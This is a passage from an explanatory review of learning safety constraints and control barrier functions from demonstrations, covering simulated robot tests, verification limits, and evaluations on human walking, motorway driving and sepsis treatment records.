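Retraining $B$ in every round is slow, so in most of their experiments Yang and Sibai use the simple next-state check against $\hat c$ instead and train $B$ only in the last round.

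### Four simulated systems

The simplest test system was a robot in two dimensions that sets its own velocity and must pass a round obstacle. The others were an inverted pendulum that must stay within limits on its angle and speed, a Dubins car that moves at constant speed past a square obstacle, and a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that starts tilted and must not hit the ground. The number of demonstrations ranged from 60 for the quadrotor to 150 for the simple robot. To measure how much inferring the labels hurts performance, Yang and Sibai also trained a barrier on states with true labels. Each table cell gives the collision rate, then the share of runs that reached the goal.

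| System | ICL-CBF | True labels | ROCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot | 0% / 80.6% | 0% / 86.2% | 0% / 9.8% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% / 99.8% | 0.6% / 99.4% | 5.0% / 95.0% |
| Dubins car | 1.8% / 97.6% | 0.3% / 99.6% | 69.3% / 6.4% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% / 77.2% | 1.5% / 98.0% | 75.0% / 0% |

On the first three systems, inferred labels worked almost as well as true ones. On the quadrotor, which has six state dimensions, they led to about eleven times as many collisions as true labels did. The shortcut explains roughly half of that gap. Without it, the collision rate fell to 9.3%, still six times the rate with true labels, and the success rate rose to 87.6%, but training took about 25% longer.

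The same experiments show what the barrier adds to the constraint. The quadrotor crashed in 17.1% of runs with the barrier filter, and in 32.1% when it had no barrier and instead checked the final constraint one step ahead on a grid of controls. A grid with nine times as many controls reduced this to 24.2%, which suggests that part of the difference comes from the grid's coarseness, but it took about seven times as long to run as the barrier filter. On the simple robot, which can stop instantly, the filters avoided every collision with or without a barrier.

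ROCBF, one of two baselines, learns a barrier from demonstrations by treating the outer edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. On the pendulum, it misclassified some states near the centre of the safe region as edge states. The other baseline, iDBF, learns to imitate the demonstrator and labels a state unsafe if it results from an action the demonstrator would be unlikely to take. Where demonstrations lie close together, such an action often leads to another demonstrated state, so the labels conflict. iDBF had a collision rate of 2.8% on the pendulum and 65.7% on the quadrotor. Yang and Sibai expect conflicting labels to be less of a problem in systems with more dimensions.

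Neither baseline uses the reference controller, so ICL-CBF had more information. The demonstrations also suited ICL-CBF unusually well because they came from the reference controller with a good safety filter attached, so they departed from that controller's actions only for safety.

The simple robot never collided under ICL-CBF, but it failed to reach the goal in 19.4% of runs, and in 13.8% even with true labels. A filter can stop a robot short of its goal even when the barrier is correct. If the goal is directly behind a round obstacle, the reference controller proposes driving straight at the obstacle's centre. At the obstacle's edge, the permitted velocity closest to the proposed one is zero, so the robot stops. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) calls such points undesired equilibria and notes that some can attract the system from nearby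 states. The ICL-CBF test placed each goal almost opposite the starting point, which probably made stalls more common.

### Where to set the threshold

The threshold $\delta$ decides how much evidence makes a state unsafe. Suppose that filtered runs visit a small region $n_S$ times and demonstrations visit it $n_E$ times. A network flexible enough to minimise the training loss exactly would give that region the value

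$$\hat c=\frac{n_S-n_E}{n_S+n_E}.$$

At $\delta=0.6$, which Yang and Sibai used for the simple robot and the quadrotor, a region therefore counts as unsafe if the filtered runs visit it at least four times as often as the demonstrator does. At 0.3, which they used for the pendulum, the ratio only has to be a little under two. A high threshold misses dangers that the demonstrator rarely approached, while a low one marks safe places as dangerous because the demonstrator happened to visit them less. The filter then intervenes unnecessarily in those safe places.

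Performance was highly sensitive to this choice. Yang and Sibai suggest trying values between 0 and 1 and keeping the one that does best on validation data. This is easy in a simulator with a known obstacle. But the method is meant for situations where nobody can define the failure set, and there someone has to recognise the collisions in the validation data before they can be counted.

Moving the threshold doesn't help when the demonstrator departs from the reference controller for reasons other than safety. If the demonstrator always drives round a shallow puddle to keep the car clean, $\hat c$ approaches 1 there, just as it does inside a real obstacle, and the filter will steer every controller round the puddle. Gaps in the demonstrations have a similar effect. The simple robot's demonstrations clustered round the obstacle, and the learned constraint also marked open space further away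 as forbidden.

A learned filter may need a different margin after deployment, because it is least accurate where its training data was sparse. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) adjust the margin while the system runs. Their filter hands control to a backup policy when a learned safety value for the proposed action is too low. After each step, it compares its prediction with an updated estimate based on the next observation. If past predictions were too high, the margin widens and the filter switches to the backup policy sooner.

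The user chooses a target rate for these errors. With a 20% target and the settings for the Dubins car test, each error lowers an internal tolerance by 0.04 and each correct prediction raises it by 0.01, so the changes cancel out when one prediction in five is wrong. Huriot and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated car that navigates from images. The table gives averages for runs of 1,000 steps.

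| Filter | Unsafe steps | Steps under the backup policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | 0 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, 20% target | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, 10% target | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

With the 20% target, the adaptive filter had about a quarter as many unsafe steps as the fixed one, without intervening more often. All the filters greatly reduced the number of goals reached. A step counted as unsafe when the learned value was below zero, so the result was measured with the same network that runs the filter. The formal guarantee likewise bounds how often, in the long run, the network's estimate is higher than its own later estimate, not how often the car crashes. Training also used true distances to obstacles, so the experiment didn't test labels inferred from demonstrations.

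### Learning the barrier directly

It is possible to skip the separate constraint. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, train a barrier inside an imitation method that sees only the demonstrator's states, without actions or a reward. For a step from $s$ to $s'$ they define

$$D_h(s,s')=h(s')-h(s)+\alpha\big(h(s)\big),$$

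which is zero or more when the step satisfies a version of the barrier condition for discrete time steps. Training raises this number on the demonstrator's steps and lowers it on the learner's own.

Each method was tested on a small robot car in 20 trials spread over four obstacle layouts. Without the barrier, two imitation methods, GAIL and the planning-based MPAIL, collided in 10 and 6 trials respectively and never reached the goal. With the barrier, neither collided. MPAIL reached the goal 13 times but GAIL only once, so GAIL's lack of collisions is weak evidence that it is useful. Zero collisions in 20 trials is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of up to about 14%.

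This method treats everything the learner does during training as unsafe and, like SafeQIL, doesn't check whether the avoided behaviour would have earned more reward. Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that the barrier may suppress safe behaviour when the demonstrations cover only a few of the valid strategies. They also use the barrier as a reward or a planning cost, which only discourages dangerous actions, whereas a quadratic program would block them.

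### What the theorem no longer covers

The barrier theorem applies to a function that satisfies the barrier condition throughout a region. ICL-CBF trains its network to satisfy the condition at sampled states, using labels that another network inferred. The trained function can therefore violate the condition at states that weren't sampled, and the inferred labels can be wrong.

The network may not be a valid barrier, because between the sampled states there may be some where no available control satisfies the inequality. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) points out that penalising violations at sampled states is not enough to make a network a certificate. Separate software can check the condition over a whole region. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) derives an exact test for piecewise-linear networks, a very common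 type, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) gives a criterion that a general network verifier can check. Yang and Sibai report collision rates but no such proof, and the quadrotor's 17.1% collision rate shows that its filter didn't keep it safe.

The network may also be a valid barrier for the wrong set. Verification can prove that the filter keeps the system where $B\ge 0$, but not that this region is free of hazards, because the only information about hazards came from the demonstrations. If neither the demonstrator nor the simulated runs went near some danger, training provides no label there, and the sign of $B$ depends on how the network extrapolates. A car could then stay inside the verified set and still hit something the set should have excluded.

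Errors in the dynamics model can also make a filter unsafe. If it overestimates how hard the system can brake, it will approve actions from which the system can't recover. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) builds a filter for systems whose dynamics, controller and barrier are all unknown at the start. The filter never exceeds the actuators' limits, but it may relax the learned barrier condition when no action satisfies it, so that the optimization always has a solution. In those states, the filter's output is no longer guaranteed to be safe. On a simulated racing task, the filter eliminated all unsafe episodes without reducing the success rate.

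### Inferring an obstacle from another robot's filter

Filters can also reveal constraints to an observer, which is how the furniture-carrying robots of Nguyen and colleagues learn of each other's obstacles. Their filters use the discrete barrier condition

$$h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\gamma)\,h(s_t),\qquad h(s)=\|s-\theta\|^2-r^2,$$

where $\theta$ is the centre of a round obstacle, $r$ is the safety radius and $\gamma$ is the largest fraction of $h$ that one step may use up.

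Suppose a robot at position 0 can choose its next position directly and proposes to move 1 m to the right. The obstacle's centre is 3 m to the right, $r$ is 1 m and $\gamma$ is 0.5. Now $h$ is 8 and must still be at least 4 after the step, so the filter shortens the move to 0.76 m. An observer who knows $r$, $\gamma$ and the proposed move sees that the filter pushed left, so the obstacle must be on the right. Only one distance in that direction makes the inequality hold with equality after a move of 0.76 m, and that distance is 3 m.

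The barrier condition makes the inference possible this early, because a filter that only rejected positions inside the obstacle would not have changed this move. Nguyen and colleagues compared both kinds of filter in 100 simulated runs, each with two robots and two or three obstacles. With the barrier condition, the learner found 90% of the obstacles and inferred none that didn't exist, with an average of 0.1 collisions per run. With the simpler filter, it found 19%, with 5.6 collisions per run, mainly because the informed robot reacted only after its teammate had collided. An alternative method that searched for the obstacle position that best reproduced the observed action found 80%, but also inferred an average of 7.4 nonexistent obstacles per run.

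The proof that the answer is unique requires both an active filter and controls that can push the robot in enough independent directions. When the robots must also keep formation, the equations have one more unknown than they can determine. Nguyen and colleagues then start from the answer that ignores the formation and look for a nearby solution. They prove that the calculation converges under certain conditions, but because one unknown remains undetermined, it may not converge to the true obstacle.

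At first, the team's safety doesn't depend on that inference, because the informed robot keeps an extra distance from the obstacle equal to the largest permitted gap between teammates. If the safety radius is 1 m and the robots stay within 2.2 m of each other, the informed robot stays at least 3.2 m from the obstacle's centre, so its teammate can't come closer than 1 m before the teammate has learned anything.

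In tests on two four-legged robots joined by a rope, the front robot used the rear robot's actions to infer an obstacle, and then a gap between two walls, in time to avoid a collision. It received the rear robot's filtered action directly and could work out the intended action from their shared planner. An observer of a human driver would also have to estimate the intended action.

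## Has it been tested on real human behaviour?

It has been tested on real human behaviour only to a limited extent. In most studies, the demonstrator is a program that has been given the rule the learner has to find. For *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, researchers trained a policy with the true constraint, ran it, and normally kept only the runs that obeyed the constraint. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues still produced their demonstrations by solving the constrained problem directly, and they tested their method only in simulation.

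Researchers use programs to generate demonstrations because they need a right answer to score against. Nobody knows exactly which limits a human driver observes, so researchers can't check whether a learner has recovered them. But a program also satisfies the method's premises by design, because it pursues the known reward competently, obeys the rule and overlooks nothing. A high score on such data shows that an algorithm can solve the problem as stated, but not that people behave as the method assumes.

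Research on human-like behaviour may still use artificial demonstrators. In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) inferred penalties from the runs of an optimal policy with access to the true penalties. They then used a psychological model of choice to weigh the goal against the learned penalties. That model can reproduce the compromise effect, which is people's tendency to prefer a middling option to two others that are each strong in one respect. Glazier and colleagues left experiments with people to future work.

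Some experiments in earlier sections, such as those with the robot bartender and the keyboard-controlled robots, did use people, but the researchers knew the true rule and could score the result.

### Sixteen people and an obstacle

Scobee and Sastry tested their maximum-likelihood method on recordings of 16 volunteers walking to a fixed goal around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into cells one foot square and turned each walk into a sequence of cells. They got the nominal reward, which was based on distance, by applying inverse reinforcement learning to recordings of people doing the same task without the obstacle.

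The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the floor. It banned only some of the obstacle's cells, but those bans made the other cells unlikely to be visited. It also banned three cells that were free. As in the grid world, a lower threshold might have found more of the obstacle but also banned more free cells.

Three false bans are not surprising with only 16 volunteers. The threshold of 0.1 lets the algorithm ban a cell only if at least about 9.5% of walkers would be expected to cross it. If each volunteer walked once, there was a 20% chance that all of them would miss a free cell at that minimum.

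The walks without the obstacle are the best part of the design, because the researchers didn't have to guess what the walkers wanted. A reward based on distance still can't represent a habit such as keeping to the left, even if people keep to the left in both conditions. The obstacle was also an easy constraint to infer because everyone could see it and had the same reason to avoid it, which is not true of most rules of driving or medicine.

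### Recorded traffic with an artificial driver

The 2022 benchmark includes real human behaviour, but only in the background. Its main tests use five simulated robots and two motorway tasks. Each robot has a hidden limit on its position, placed where the reward encourages it to go. In the pole-balancing task, the cart gets ten times as much reward per step once it is 0.01 to the left of centre, but it must not go beyond 0.015. It can therefore get the higher reward safely only within a strip 0.005 wide.

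The motorway tasks use highD, a set of drone recordings from German motorways, which the researchers cut into 3,041 scenes. The learner controls one car in each scene while the others follow their recorded paths. The hidden rule is either a top speed of 40 m/s (144 km/h) or a minimum distance of 20 m from other cars. The demonstrations come from a policy trained with access to this rule, although the paper introduces the task as learning from human drivers' trajectories.

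The limits aren't those of human drivers either. The researchers also tried speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s, but the learner's car starts at a real car's recorded speed, which in many scenes was already above the limit. Cars in the recordings average about 30 m/s, so the usual advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front would mean a gap of 60 m. When the researchers required 60 m, or even 40 m, the policy learned to drive off the road to keep its distance. They settled on 20 m, which a car travelling at 30 m/s covers in two-thirds of a second.

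The table shows the share of test runs in which each method's policy broke the hidden rule.

| Task | Plain classifier | GAIL variant | Maximum-entropy method | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 47% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pole balancing | 58% | 100% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 84% | 42% | 88% | 59% |
| Motorway, speed | 33% | 14% | 31% | 24% |
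| Motorway, distance | 33% | 19% | 41% | 31% |

No method was best throughout. The GAIL variant broke the motorway rules least often, but it left the road much more often than the others. Its average rewards were about −19 and −17, while the other methods' ranged from about −1 to 5. When the researchers imposed both motorway rules at once, rewards fell considerably and violation rates stayed about the same. Collisions remained a problem for all the methods, especially under the distance rule.

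Later work has improved on some of these figures. For example, Subramanian and colleagues' CA-ICRL brought the violation rate on Swimmer below 30%. But its demonstrators were artificial too, so this improvement in the algorithm isn't evidence about people.

### Learning from the drivers themselves

In *How To Not Drive*, Rezaee and Yadmellat (2021) used human drivers as demonstrators, recorded by overhead cameras on a stretch of the US 101 motorway. They first trained a network to estimate how typical a driving situation and manoeuvre were of the recordings. A planner then generated 91 candidate paths for a car and chose the highest-reward path that the current constraint allowed. Wherever this path was unlike anything the human drivers did, the learner marked it as forbidden, and the process repeated.

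With the finished constraint, the planner collided or left the road in less than 1% of cases. The collision rate is a useful measure because anyone can recognise a collision without knowing what rule the drivers were following. The result is still far from safe driving, since even one collision in a thousand manoeuvres would be unacceptable on a real road. Rezaee and Yadmellat also had no simulator that could predict how other drivers would react, so during training the other cars repeated their recorded movements whatever the planned car did.

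Gaurav and colleagues applied their soft-constraint method to the highD dataset and inferred a following gap of about 3 to 4.5 seconds, with the distance growing with speed. That pattern is sensible, but the gap is well above the advised two seconds. At 30 m/s, it amounts to 90 to 135 m. These drivers may have been cautious, or traffic may have been so thin that they had nobody to follow closely.

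A more recent system, *DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025), learned from recordings of an urban junction and then drove in scenes from another junction recording, a motorway and a roundabout. It gave every change from one state to the next a score $\phi$, trained to be low for the changes human drivers made, and its planner had to keep $\phi$ at or below 0.05. The training doesn't account for whether a rarer manoeuvre would have served the driver better, so $\phi$ may measure how unusual a change is more than whether it is forbidden.

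In the main result, the system broke the learned constraint 0.00% of the time on the motorway and the roundabout. However, a violation meant that $\phi$ was above 0.05, and the planner was designed to keep $\phi$ below 0.05. The result therefore shows that the planner worked, but not whether the constraint was right. On the first junction, all four planners in the comparison, including a simple search method, had a violation rate of 0.00%.

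The limits that Geng and colleagues set by hand are more informative. DRIVE broke the collision rule, which requires a distance of at least 10 m from the vehicle in front, at a rate of 4.6% on the motorway and 4.7% on the roundabout. In their results for both junction recordings, DRIVE had a slightly higher average violation rate than constrained policy optimisation (1.81% against 1.64%, and 3.08% against 3.05%), although they describe DRIVE's rate as the lowest of all the methods.

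### Learning from doctors' treatment records

Constraint inference suits medicine because trial runs on patients are unacceptable and doctors' caution is hard to write down. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) uses hospital records of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The treatments were intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Vasopressor doses above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute are associated with higher mortality. Doctors exceeded that level in 2.3% of decisions, while a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did so in 7.4%.

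To find what the doctors had declined to do, Fang and colleagues trained a model to imitate both the treatments and the patients' responses. They then used it to generate treatment plans aimed at an unrealistically good result, assuming that a plan expected to do better than any doctor had done probably breaks a rule. A second network learned to penalise these invented plans heavily and the recorded ones lightly. This network uses the patient's whole history, because doctors often treat patients in the same present condition differently.

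Patients with higher inferred costs were more likely to die, and costs also rose with abnormal blood pressure, heart rate and blood test results. Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that the costs reflect the quality of medical decisions. But the same pattern would appear if the network had only learned how ill each patient was, since very ill patients have abnormal readings and die more often even when their doctors treat them well.

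Another test started with equal numbers of patients who had survived and died. Fang and colleagues ranked them by how close the policy's dose was to the doctor's, then calculated the percentage of survivors in the closer half. If closeness had nothing to do with survival, that figure would be about 50%. Their best policy scored 60.0%, against 51.2% for the ordinary reinforcement learning baseline. The same type of policy with no constraint scored 58.9%, so the inferred constraint accounted for only a small part of that gain. The constraint helped more with some other training algorithms, but with one of them, a cost function written by a language model did better.

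This score is also biased towards low doses. Mildly ill patients tend to need little vasopressor and tend to survive, so a policy that always recommends a low dose will match doctors' doses most closely for patients who survived.

The constrained policy recommended low doses. None exceeded 0.11, let alone 0.75, and the typical range is 0.1 to 0.2. Fang and colleagues consider this appropriate, and the policy is less extreme than one trained with hand-written costs, which recommended no vasopressor. Still, some patients may need more than 0.11, and we can't tell from the records what would have happened to them under this policy.

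Statistical estimates of how the policy would have performed contradicted each other. The weighted importance sampling estimator ranked it above all nine alternatives, while the doubly robust estimator ranked it last. The policy's typical error relative to the doctors' vasopressor doses was 1.13, compared with 0.32 for never giving the drug. If both analyses used the same scale, these figures are inconsistent, because a policy whose doses never exceed 0.11 could have an error of at most 0.43.

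### Judging a constraint when nobody knows the true one

Researchers can check an inferred constraint using only more recordings. They set some aside, infer the constraint from the rest, and calculate how probable it makes the ones set aside. If the constraint bans something harmless, someone in the held-out group will eventually do it, and a hard ban will give that recording a probability of zero. A small allowance for lapses keeps a single recording from deciding the result. Scobee and Sastry's 16 volunteers would suit this test. Researchers could infer the map from 15 of them, test it on the other, and repeat this for each person. Holding out people is better than holding out individual walks, because another walk by the same person will probably show the same habits.

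This check is much less able to distinguish a safety constraint from a habit that everyone shares. In the three-route example, if the held-out runs also all use route B, a ban on both A and C scores higher than a ban on A alone, even if C is harmless. Held-out likelihood measures how well a constraint predicts what people do, and people avoid many things that aren't dangerous.

Checking against a rule researchers choose, such as a 10-metre gap or a maximum dose, connects the result to a recognised danger. But it covers only dangers that somebody could already write down, where inference is least needed. It also favours excessive caution, since the policy that withheld vasopressors from everyone had a perfect record on high doses.

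Expert reviewers can suggest reasons for the demonstrators' choices, which the recordings don't include. A doctor shown a treatment that the constraint forbids might recognise that it is dangerous, that local custom avoids it, or that the hospital didn't stock the drug. Reviewers also need to see permitted treatments to spot any that should be forbidden. They may share the demonstrators' mistaken beliefs, and if the constraint is a neural network, their verdict depends on which cases someone chooses to show them.

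Collisions and deaths are among the outcomes closest to what a safety constraint is meant to prevent. However, old records only show the outcomes of the demonstrators' actions, and the sepsis study shows how hard it is to separate the effects of treatment from those of the illness. A randomised trial would solve that problem, but it would require letting the new policy act. Serious harm is also rare, so measuring it takes a lot of data. Showing with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below one in a thousand per trip takes about 3,000 trips without a collision.

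Researchers could also study people by imposing a rule themselves, so that they know which constraint the method should infer. They might tell half of a group of volunteers that part of an empty floor is off limits and let the other half walk freely. The free walkers would show what people want without the rule, and the others would demonstrate a known constraint. This would test the method on human inconsistency and habit, but not on tacit rules, because researchers could have given the robot any rule they can explain to volunteers.
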